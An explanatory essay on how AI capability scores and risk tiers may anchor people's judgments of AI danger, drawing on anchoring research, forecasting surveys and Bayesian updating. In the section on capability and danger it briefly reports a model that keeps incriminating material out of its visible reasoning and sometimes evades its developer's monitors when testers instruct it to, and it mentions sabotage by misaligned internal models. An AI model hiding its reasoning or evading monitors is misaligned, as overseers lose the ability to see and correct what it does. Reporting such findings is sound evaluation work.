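# How published capability scores and risk tiers anchor human judgments of AI danger

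## Published scores, risk tiers and the anchoring effect

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to drift towards a number or category they saw shortly before judging. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, often with questions about prices, quantities and prison sentences. AI developers, outside evaluators who test models or review developers' risk assessments, and some governments now publish scores and risk tiers that indicate how capable or dangerous an AI system is. Journalists, legislators and auditors will often see one of these ratings before forming any view of the system. The rating may inform their view, as its publisher intends, but it may also influence them more than its content warrants. Nearly all the experiments on anchoring come from outside AI, so claims about how strongly it affects judgments of AI danger are largely inferences from other fields.

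### Scores, system cards and tiers

A capability score is a published measure of what an AI system can do. The simplest is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the system solves. METR, a non-profit evaluator, publishes a more complex score called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Both kinds of score describe performance on tests, and drawing conclusions about harm from them requires a separate argument.

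Many scores reach the public in a system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and risk assessment. System cards can be very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, covers the handling of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), health advice, false statements, deception of users and much else. The section on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. Someone who follows Astra through the news is far more likely to see the one-word result, "Critical", than to read that section.

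That word names a risk tier, a category that a developer or a law assigns to an AI system, its safeguards or its use according to danger. A threshold is the line a system crosses to move into a higher tier or trigger a duty. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, add that a tier should fix in advance which precautions apply to the systems in it. They would base tiers on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. In their example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable.

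Most developers' schemes instead set their thresholds by capability. According to Caputo and colleagues, this is more practical because capability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely and how bad a harm would be.

The thresholds are paragraphs of prose, and applying them takes judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automated research and development. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. No single test could settle whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold.

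Readers can also easily mistake what has met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But a reader who hears only that "Anthropic has crossed its research threshold" will naturally assume that the newest model crossed it.

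### Who publishes what

OpenAI and Anthropic have the two most discussed schemes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. The harms at issue are death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce new ones. Google DeepMind has a comparable document, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by use. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) describes the Act's four risk levels, with social scoring as an example of unacceptable risk, safety components in critical infrastructure as high risk, and chatbots as limited risk.

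| Publisher | Figure | What it grades | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds (policy version 3.4, July 2026) | Abilities of its models; in one case also the pace of AI progress | Stronger precautions are due |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3 | Safeguards now in place | How strong the protection around a model is |
| OpenAI | High and Critical capability (framework version 2, April 2025) | A model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | The model needs matching safeguards before release and, if Critical, during development too |
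| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels (2025 version) | A model's abilities | Without mitigations, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
| METR | Time horizon | Performance on tasks of varying length | How long a task the system can complete half the time |
| EU AI Act | Unacceptable, high, limited and low risk | The use of an AI system | Which legal duties apply, from a ban downwards |

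Two of these rows may change soon. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, after five revisions in a year. In August, OpenAI promised to revise its framework because it wanted an approach that extends beyond the existing one (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

As the third column shows, these labels apply to different things. In the current version of Anthropic's policy, "ASL-3" refers to the protections the company maintains around its models, although the term sounds like a measurement of a model and did cover models in the earliest version. The EU's "high risk" describes how a system is used, while OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do. Schnitzer and colleagues add that one system can be both high-risk and limited-risk under the Act. The Act also has a separate category, outside its four levels, for general-purpose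 models with systemic risk. A chatbot built on a model that OpenAI rates Critical could therefore be limited-risk under the Act without either label being wrong.

### Capability and danger

Capability is what a system can do, while danger is how likely it is to cause harm, and how much, in the conditions where people actually run it. The history of Astra in late summer 2026 shows how much the two can differ.

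OpenAI first disclosed on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, which none of its earlier models had reached. On that basis alone, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unreported security holes and develop attacks on them, even in many strongly defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September.

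OpenAI attached its highest warning to Astra and then offered it to the general public, which would be bizarre if capability were the same thing as danger. The company's case for the release rests on factors other than capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards, including greater resistance to jailbreaks than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and monitoring of all outside use in which the model operates tools. Most of the tests supporting these safeguards are OpenAI's own. It is fair to ask whether the safeguards are enough, but that is a separate question from whether Astra can break into computers.

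How dangerous a system is also depends on what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developer or user intends) about half as often as Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor, because it is less likely than Sol to write incriminating material into its visible reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. Readers cannot learn either finding from the word "Critical".

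A model's danger also depends on who has access to it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep pace. Such a pause reduces the number of people who could misuse a finished model without changing its capabilities. It does less to reduce the danger inside the company. In its policy, Anthropic treats sabotage by a misaligned model as most pressing, in the near term, for systems that AI companies use heavily internally, because such systems could influence how their successors are trained and how people assess those successors.

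A model's risk also depends on how it is used. The same model can answer questions about a parcel delivery or help run a power grid, and a failure would do more harm in the second job. Caputo and colleagues therefore want tiers to account for the abilities of likely users and the environment around the system, with public AI safety institutes supplying what developers cannot know. Anthropic's chief executive takes a similar view of safeguards and oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the size of AI risk depends on how developers build, test and restrain their systems, rather than being a fixed probability of disaster.

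A capability rating can overstate or understate a model's danger. A very capable model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than its tier suggests, and a middling model with no safeguards and access to critical machinery may be more dangerous. The rating can also understate capability. Caputo and colleagues note that tests yield lower bounds, since a system may be able to do things that its testers failed to elicit.

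### Who uses the figures

Members of the public decide whether to use a product, how much to worry about the technology, and what to ask of elected representatives. Few have the time or training to work through a system card, so they get much of their information from a tier or a headline score. Caputo and colleagues count informing the public among the main benefits of tiers, because a clear category lets people see how much risk society is accepting and argue about it. They also observe that companies set the boundaries between tiers where regulators have not stepped in.

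Policymakers decide which systems and developers should carry legal duties, where to set legal thresholds, and whether to restrict a particular model. They see published scores and risk tiers as evidence about individual systems, and they have also borrowed from the design of companies' safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

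An auditor has the narrower job of deciding whether a developer's risk assessment is sound. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that gives its view of the overall danger from its models. Under its policy, it gives outside reviewers a nearly unredacted copy and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the rigour of the reasoning and any key claims they dispute. OpenAI has begun to host evaluators on its premises, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic hopes that reviewers' judgments will carry "significant weight in the eyes of the public". If they do, any influence the developer's rating has on a reviewer will also reach the public under the reviewer's independent name.

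### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, in front of their participants. The wheel looked fair, but they had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and next asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 45% among people who saw 65 and 25% among people who saw 10.

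An anchor is a number or category that a person sees before making a judgment, and the judgment may move towards it. The anchoring effect is any movement towards the anchor beyond what its information justifies. Here the anchor was the number on the wheel, which carried no information about the United Nations, so the whole gap of 20 percentage points between the groups counts as anchoring. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect, and its size varies considerably with the task.

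### What anchoring is easily confused with

Unlike the numbers on the wheel, published AI ratings usually carry information. People may change their minds or behavior after seeing a rating for several reasons, and anchoring accounts for only some of the change.

A rule tied to a risk rating can change what people do without anchoring them, because anchoring is a change in their estimate of the danger. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and on 7 August the company halted work that did not meet its new controls. An engineer could have complied while privately thinking the danger was trivial, or far worse than the tier implied.

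Deference to authority also changes estimates, but it depends on who supplied the number. Someone who adopts METR's figure because METR has a record of careful testing has a reason, good or bad, and would give the same number less weight if it came from a stranger. The wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment had no reputation, but its numbers still shifted people's estimates. Deference and anchoring are hard to separate in real ratings because a tier nearly always carries the name of a developer, evaluator or government.

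Framing effects come from wording. A time horizon of four hours means that a system succeeds at about half of four-hour tasks and fails at the other half. If readers told about the failures worry less than readers told about the successes, the cause is framing, since both groups saw the same value. To detect anchoring, an experimenter has to show the groups different values. Tier names make the two effects hard to separate, because a word like "Critical" marks a position on a scale, as a number would, and is also alarming.

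Learning from evidence is the hardest of the four to separate from anchoring because it moves a judgment in the same direction. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of some AI-enabled disaster at 10%, reads a developer's published estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%. If the evidence behind the developer's estimate justifies a move to 25%, then learning accounts for 15 points of the change and anchoring for the other 15. The difficulty is determining that 25% figure. Tversky and Kahneman didn't have to do this because the numbers on their wheel gave participants no evidence about the answer.

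## How a number pulls a later judgment

Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune opened a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups of people. How impressive that is depends on the anchors, since 10 and 65 leave far more room for disagreement than 30 and 40 would. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a measure in 1995 that takes this into account. Their anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. For the wheel, it comes to:

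(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The index is 0 when the anchors made no difference and 1 when the estimates were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the number on the wheel.

The index is harder to apply to AI ratings because it counts all movement toward the anchor, justified or not. Suppose one group reads that a developer puts the chance of some disaster at 10%, another reads 60%, and the groups then give median estimates of 20% and 38%. The index is again 0.36, but part of the gap may reflect sensible learning from the developer's estimate. The index also requires anchors and estimates in the same units. Tiers such as "High" and "Critical" can't be subtracted, and dividing a difference in judged danger by a difference in hours of task length doesn't give a proportion.

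### The size of the effect

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the typical spread of estimates within a group, with a slight correction for small samples. It avoids the problem of units because its formula leaves out the distance between the anchors. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in Management Science, Schley and Weingarten gathered 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them comparing high anchors with low ones. They found a g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person shown a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the people shown a low one. The effect stayed large after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

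The results behind that average vary widely, and an estimated 94% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the 0.825 figure can't be assumed to apply to system cards. The effect was smaller, or absent, for numbers that people encountered only incidentally, for random numbers and for anchors on a different dimension from the estimate. It was also smaller when participants had an incentive to be accurate or when experimenters tried to counteract the bias.

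In the standard anchoring experiment, people first say whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, which forces them to think about the anchor. An incidental anchor is a number they merely see, like the one on an athlete's shirt. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that incidental anchoring effects do not hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. A benchmark score that someone scrolls past therefore probably has little effect, but a reader who stops to ask whether a model is as dangerous as its rating implies is much closer to the position of participants in the standard experiment.

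The most famous anchoring experiment used a random number from a wheel, but people may respond less to numbers they know are random. If so, some of the effect in other experiments probably comes from participants treating the number as a hint. A published AI rating is a real hint, so it could influence judgments more than the wheel did without causing any more anchoring.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. Studies that pay for accuracy may differ from other studies in many other ways, so comparing them can mislead. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, also describes a new experiment with 1,968 participants, for which the researchers registered their plans in advance. Anchors from a different dimension and debiasing attempts again weakened the effect, but incentives did not. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a separate account of the experiment, adds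 that more extreme anchors and cognitive load (having to keep something else in mind) strengthened the effect. An analyst with a professional stake in getting the answer right may not be much less susceptible to anchoring than anyone else, particularly late in a long day of reading risk reports.

Anchoring also seems less dependable when people state what something is worth to them. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. The early studies found strong, consistent effects, but later ones found weaker and less consistent ones. Many AI policy questions, such as how much growth a country should give up for a lower risk of disaster, are closer to valuations than to estimates of fact. An anchor could therefore shift a legislator's estimate of the danger without changing their vote.

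### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. On this account, a person starts from the anchor, decides it is wrong, and moves away from it until reaching a value that seems plausible. Suppose someone vaguely believes that African countries make up between 25% and 45% of the United Nations. This person would stop at 45% when adjusting down from 65%, and at 25% when adjusting up from 10%. Continuing to the middle of the plausible range would give 35% in both cases, and the anchor would have no effect.

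If anchoring happens because people adjust away from the anchor and stop too soon, people with less time should stop even sooner and stay closer to it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model and tested it in four studies with 898 participants. They could not confirm that time pressure had this effect. In the two studies where they let people respond faster, by using a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, but they still think another adjustment model is the field's best hope.

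Adjustment should also depend on effort. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated influential work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich and found no sign that enjoying hard thinking, being under mental load or being warned about the bias changed how strongly people anchored. But load did strengthen anchoring in the experiment on 1,968 people, so it is not yet clear whether a distracted reader of a system card is more susceptible than an attentive one.

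Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility, in the late 1990s. They argued that comparing something with an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits the anchor. Someone who has to decide whether the average new car costs more or less than $90,000 will briefly consider whether it costs about that much, and will think of luxury cars. Those cars are still in mind when the person estimates the price, so the estimate is high. Similarly, a reader wondering whether an AI model deserves the label "Critical" would think first of power cuts and stolen data, and only later, if at all, of the safeguards around the model.

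This account would make anchoring more worrying, since the anchor would change which evidence a person considers. But some experiments have not supported it. Adam Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of its key results. Štěpán Bahník found in 2021 that anchoring did not activate examples associated with the anchor value. The account predicts that it would, as with the luxury cars in the example.

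Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor distorts the response scale without changing the underlying belief. A 5% chance looks high after a run of figures below 0.1% and low after a figure of 60%. Two people with the same picture of a danger could then report different numbers because they had different numbers in mind when they answered. If scale distortion fully explained anchoring, anchors would distort surveys and written risk estimates but do less damage to decisions that people make without first writing down a number. Bahník has challenged this account too, in the 2021 paper *Anchoring without scale distortion*.

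A large German survey shows how hard it is to tell these processes apart outside the laboratory. *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that 3,942 adults gave in 2017 about annual government spending on culture, defence, public safety, education and social security. People who received no help guessed, on average, 25 billion euros for education, where the true figure was 95 billion, and 55 billion for social security, where it was 227 billion. Three other groups saw the correct figure for one area and then estimated the rest.

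People who saw the education figure gave higher estimates for every area, and those who saw the larger social security figure gave even higher ones. People who saw the defence figure, 27 billion, gave lower estimates for every area except culture. Respondents' ranking of the areas hardly changed. Scale distortion would produce that pattern, since it stretches or shrinks all the numbers together, but so would learning, since people can infer from one true figure roughly how large government budgets are. The two larger figures reduced the underestimates for expensive areas but led people to overestimate the cheap ones, and total error rose. The shifts also partly carried over to respondents' spending preferences, which a purely verbal change in how they used the scale would not easily explain.

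Each of the three accounts has failed some tests, and anchoring may involve more than one process. For AI ratings, the important open question is whether an anchor changes what people believe about a danger or mainly the number they write down.

### Susceptible people and precise numbers

Knowing who resists anchors would be useful, for example when choosing auditors. Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for links between susceptibility and intelligence, narcissism and other traits, with contradictory results. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues attribute these contradictions to poor measurement. They assembled data on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tasks measure individual susceptibility with very low reliability, meaning that a person's score on some of the questions is a poor guide to their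 score on the others. Where the reliability was acceptable, they doubted that the scores measured susceptibility at all.

These results don't cast doubt on the average effect of anchors, which can be reliable even when individual responses are unpredictable. But they mean that no one can currently test a panel of reviewers, pick out the people who are immune to anchors, and give them the job. They also make it unwise for any expert to claim such immunity.

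The precision of the number may matter as well. Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy found in 2008 that people adjust less from a precise anchor than from a round one. People might therefore adjust less from a benchmark score of 87.3% than from "almost 90%". Researchers have offered two explanations. People may think in smaller steps when the anchor is precise, so the same number of steps moves them less far from it. They may also assume that anyone who gives such an exact figure knows the subject well. Marie-Lena Frech and colleagues examined both explanations in 2020, in negotiations and estimation tasks.

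Assuming that a precise score comes from a competent source is a form of deference, and for AI it can be a mistake. A test with a thousand questions can give a score exact to one decimal place, even when nobody knows within a factor of ten how much harm that score implies. None of the precision research mentioned here used AI ratings, so applying it to them is a reasonable guess.

### Why a tier should pull harder than a score

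The most useful finding for AI in this literature is that an anchor has less effect, or none, when it measures a different dimension (that is, a different quantity) from the one being judged. Height and width are different dimensions, even though both are measured in metres, so a question about a building's height should shift a later estimate of its height more than an estimate of its width.

A capability score measures test performance rather than danger, so its direct effect on judgments of danger should be weak. A risk tier rates danger, or at least seems to, so its effect should be stronger. This prediction is an inference from experiments on other topics. No known experiment has randomly assigned people to see an AI system's score or its tier and then compared their estimates of the danger.

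The prediction concerns only the direct pull of the number. A high score can also change a judgment of danger through reasoning. For example, a reader may infer that a model that is good at programming could probably write malicious software, and is therefore more dangerous than the previous model. This reasoning may be sound or sloppy, and its influence may be large.

Test scores and probabilities of disaster are different dimensions, but both are often percentages, so a person who has just read "90%" might give a higher percentage for something else. The experiments on different dimensions suggest that this effect would be small. In the German survey, a figure for education spending moved estimates of defence spending, which suggests a stronger spillover between different things on the same dimension. By analogy, a danger rating for one model might move judgments of its competitors. And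 since OpenAI uses the words "High" and "Critical" for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement alike, a "Critical" in cybersecurity might also raise readers' estimates of the biological danger, even though the rating contains no information about it.

Tiers also complicate the prediction. OpenAI's categories officially describe capability, so they should anchor a specialist who reads them as intended less than a member of the public who mistakes "Critical" for a statement about danger. And nearly all of the research pooled by Schley and Weingarten concerns numbers, so applying it to tiers requires the further assumption that a ranked word anchors judgment the way a number does.

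### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The closest numerical evidence about AI comes from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The participants were specialists in nuclear, biological and AI risk, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the final figures were 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

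The institute also asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, and their answers fell between those of the two groups. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said this at first made him wonder what the institute had gained by consulting experts.

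The institute then questioned the same pool of graduates in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

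New evidence about AI could not account for this, because the graduates received none. But anchoring may not be the only cause, and the published medians don't show how much each possible cause contributed. The institute changed the format from percentages to odds, which is a framing effect if the same chance looks different in the two formats. It also added examples, several with tiny odds, which are possible anchors. And it asked people a question they had already answered, which may have suggested to some of them that their original answers were too high.

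Readers of the institute's announcement proposed a way to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format. One group would see the rare events again, this time as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%. Another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die or a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the estimates stayed tiny in the first group and rose in the second, that would mean the examples caused the difference. The opposite result would mean the format did.

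The institute ran a partial test. It removed the lowest of its examples and asked members of the public again, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thought these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is as low as risks get. The second reading fits scale distortion well, because "extremely unlikely" stays fixed in a person's mind while the number that expresses it moves by several orders of magnitude. Karger also gave an example in the opposite direction, paraphrasing an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to be optimistic about the chance of AI causing human extinction and settled on about 15%.

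Reference numbers can improve a judgment as well as distort it, so the lower figures are not necessarily the more accurate ones. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez started below 1 in a million, heard the figure for lightning, and moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. A single good guess could be luck, and Karger said that the institute did not yet know whether examples improve accuracy on average. Researchers can check an estimate for stings against the true value, but they have no known frequency of extinction by AI to check against.

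### Whether experts would move as far

The experts' figures carry more weight in public debate than those of 912 graduates, so it matters a great deal whether wording sways them as easily. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity below the announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more at home with probabilities than the public is. That is plausible, but an effect smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be very large. A critic replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the estimates. As of September 2024, when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

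AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers makes the fullest case for taking experts' percentages at face value. In 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, and the median chance they gave for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. AI Impacts argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be odd if those too were clumsy attempts to express a tiny chance. The group adds that the enormous drop among the graduates has been observed only once, as far as it knows.

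The median graduate answered 5%, but the median in the same pool later came out at 1 in 15 million, so rounding to whole numbers does not explain the difference. AI researchers may well be more consistent, since they work with numbers for a living, but agreement across the versions of the AI Impacts question does not show this. Those versions varied the cause of the disaster and the time period, and none offered rare events for comparison.

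AI Impacts has a better argument, based on evidence from people who have thought about the subject at length. If a few examples of rare events were enough to lower an estimate by orders of magnitude, people who reflect on AI risk for years should come across such examples and lower their estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not. This does not settle the matter, because worried people are more likely to think about the subject in the first place, but it makes it hard to believe that the experts' 5% is merely a result of being asked for a percentage.

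The format question matters more now that these figures reach a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm in September after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a post on X that drew more than 110 million views. Lawmakers and investors learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Unlike a benchmark score, such a figure is an estimate of the same quantity the listener is about to judge. A senator who hears "20%" and then has to give their own estimate has both an anchor and a format, and few people in that position would think to answer in odds.

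### The dispute over "slow progress"

A survey can also anchor people through the answers it offers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, November 2025) is the first report on a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. One question offered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for progress slower than "slow".

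A critic objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and produce a short song as good as a major label's. Robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. The critic argued that the institute had nudged everyone's expectations upwards by calling this scenario slow and making it the bottom of the scale. The critic's main evidence that wording could have such an effect was the graduates' answers about extinction, which had varied so much with the form of the question.

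One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this, and the survey had other questions that covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a fair answer to the claim that the scenario was wildly ambitious, but it does not address the anchoring, because a description can pull estimates upwards whether or not AI later exceeds it. To test for anchoring, the institute would have to give some panelists a slow scenario with much less progress and compare their answers with everyone else's. The author said that the panel would include tests of framing and that the results would follow.

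Another objection was that the report misdescribed its numbers. It originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute had asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when 2030 came. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%.

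The institute asked indirectly because in 2030 it will be able to check a prediction about the panel's votes, while people may still be arguing about which scenario came true. It also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. But it accepted the correction, which is recorded in the discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its post about the panel. The revised text gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Readers who remembered "a 23% chance" from the first version were remembering a probability that the institute had never asked the experts to give.

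## When it is right to follow a published rating

A developer's staff have usually spent months testing a model that a legislator has never used. If they publish a rating and the legislator's opinion moves towards it, the obvious explanation is that the legislator has learned something. Someone who ignored every official rating would avoid anchoring but be badly informed. We can't call the legislator's shift anchoring until we know how far a sensible reader would have moved.

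Statisticians have one answer for when to follow a numerical score and another for when to follow a category, such as a risk tier. Both depend on how reliable the rating is, which is usually the hardest thing to find out for AI.

### How far to move towards a number

Suppose a reader has a rough estimate of some quantity and then sees a published figure for the same quantity. The correct weight to put on the new figure is:

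weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The reader should move part of the way from their old estimate to the published one. The share of the distance to move is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. The prior variance measures how unsure the reader was beforehand, and the error variance measures how far the publisher's figures tend to fall from the truth. Each is the square of a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a miss.

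In an invented example, a reader guesses that a model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, with a standard deviation of 15 points. An evaluator whose figures have a standard deviation of 10 points reports 70%. The weight on the evaluator's figure is 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69, so the reader should move to about 61%. If the evaluator's standard deviation were 30 points, the weight would be 225 / (225 + 900), or 0.2, and the reader should move only to 46%.

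The formula assumes that both uncertainties follow a bell curve, that the two errors are unrelated, and that the publisher is as likely to be too high as too low. A reader who thinks a developer's figures run low should correct for that before applying the formula. The error variance also has to include more than statistical noise. If testers fail to draw out an ability that the model has, running more tasks will make the score more precise but not more accurate.

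The imaginary legislator who went from 10% to 40% after reading a developer's estimate of 60% gave that estimate a weight of 0.6. If the developer's error variance is a little over twice the legislator's prior variance, the correct weight is 0.3, and the legislator should have moved only to 25%. If the two variances are equal, the correct answer is 35%, and the legislator overshot by only 5 points. If the developer's error variance is half the legislator's prior variance, the correct answer is 43%, and the legislator moved too little. Whether the legislator was anchored or stubborn therefore depends on the ratio of the two variances, which nobody has measured.

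In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared real officials' judgments with this formula, though on aid programmes rather than AI. They recruited 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events and offices. In the main experiment, participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw two hypothetical study results, and then assigned probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than each participant expected, and how wide the margins of error were.

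Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad. In one analysis, the weight they gave good news was about 0.17 higher, although the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant among people whose weights fell between 0 and 1. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the data on this were noisier. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after seeing six studies, a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the formula implies and be too confident in that estimate. The three professions did not differ significantly in these biases.

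The finding about margins of error matters more for AI ratings than the finding about the preference for good news. A reader who ignores margins of error will adjust their judgment as much for a rough guess as for a careful measurement, and will therefore be anchored by the guess. The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI, but if it holds there, officials would respond more to a reassuring rating than to an alarming one.

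### How far to move towards a tier

Nobody can average a percentage with the word "Critical", so tiers need Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this case it is:

P(dangerous, given the tier) = P(tier, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(tier)

The numbers in this example are also invented. Before seeing any rating, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will give dangerous help to someone planning an attack. The developer assigns its top tier to 90% of the models that would give such help. As a precaution, it also assigns that tier to 45% of the models that would not.

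Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those get the top tier. So do 405 of the 900 harmless models. The tier therefore contains 495 models, of which 90 are dangerous, so the reader's probability that a model in it is dangerous should rise from 10% to 18%. If the developer instead assigns the tier to just 5% of harmless models, it contains 90 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones, and the probability should rise to 67%.

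| Share of harmless models put in the top tier | Models in the tier | Dangerous ones among them | Chance of danger if in the tier | Chance of danger if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 495 | 90 | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 135 | 90 | 67% | 1% |

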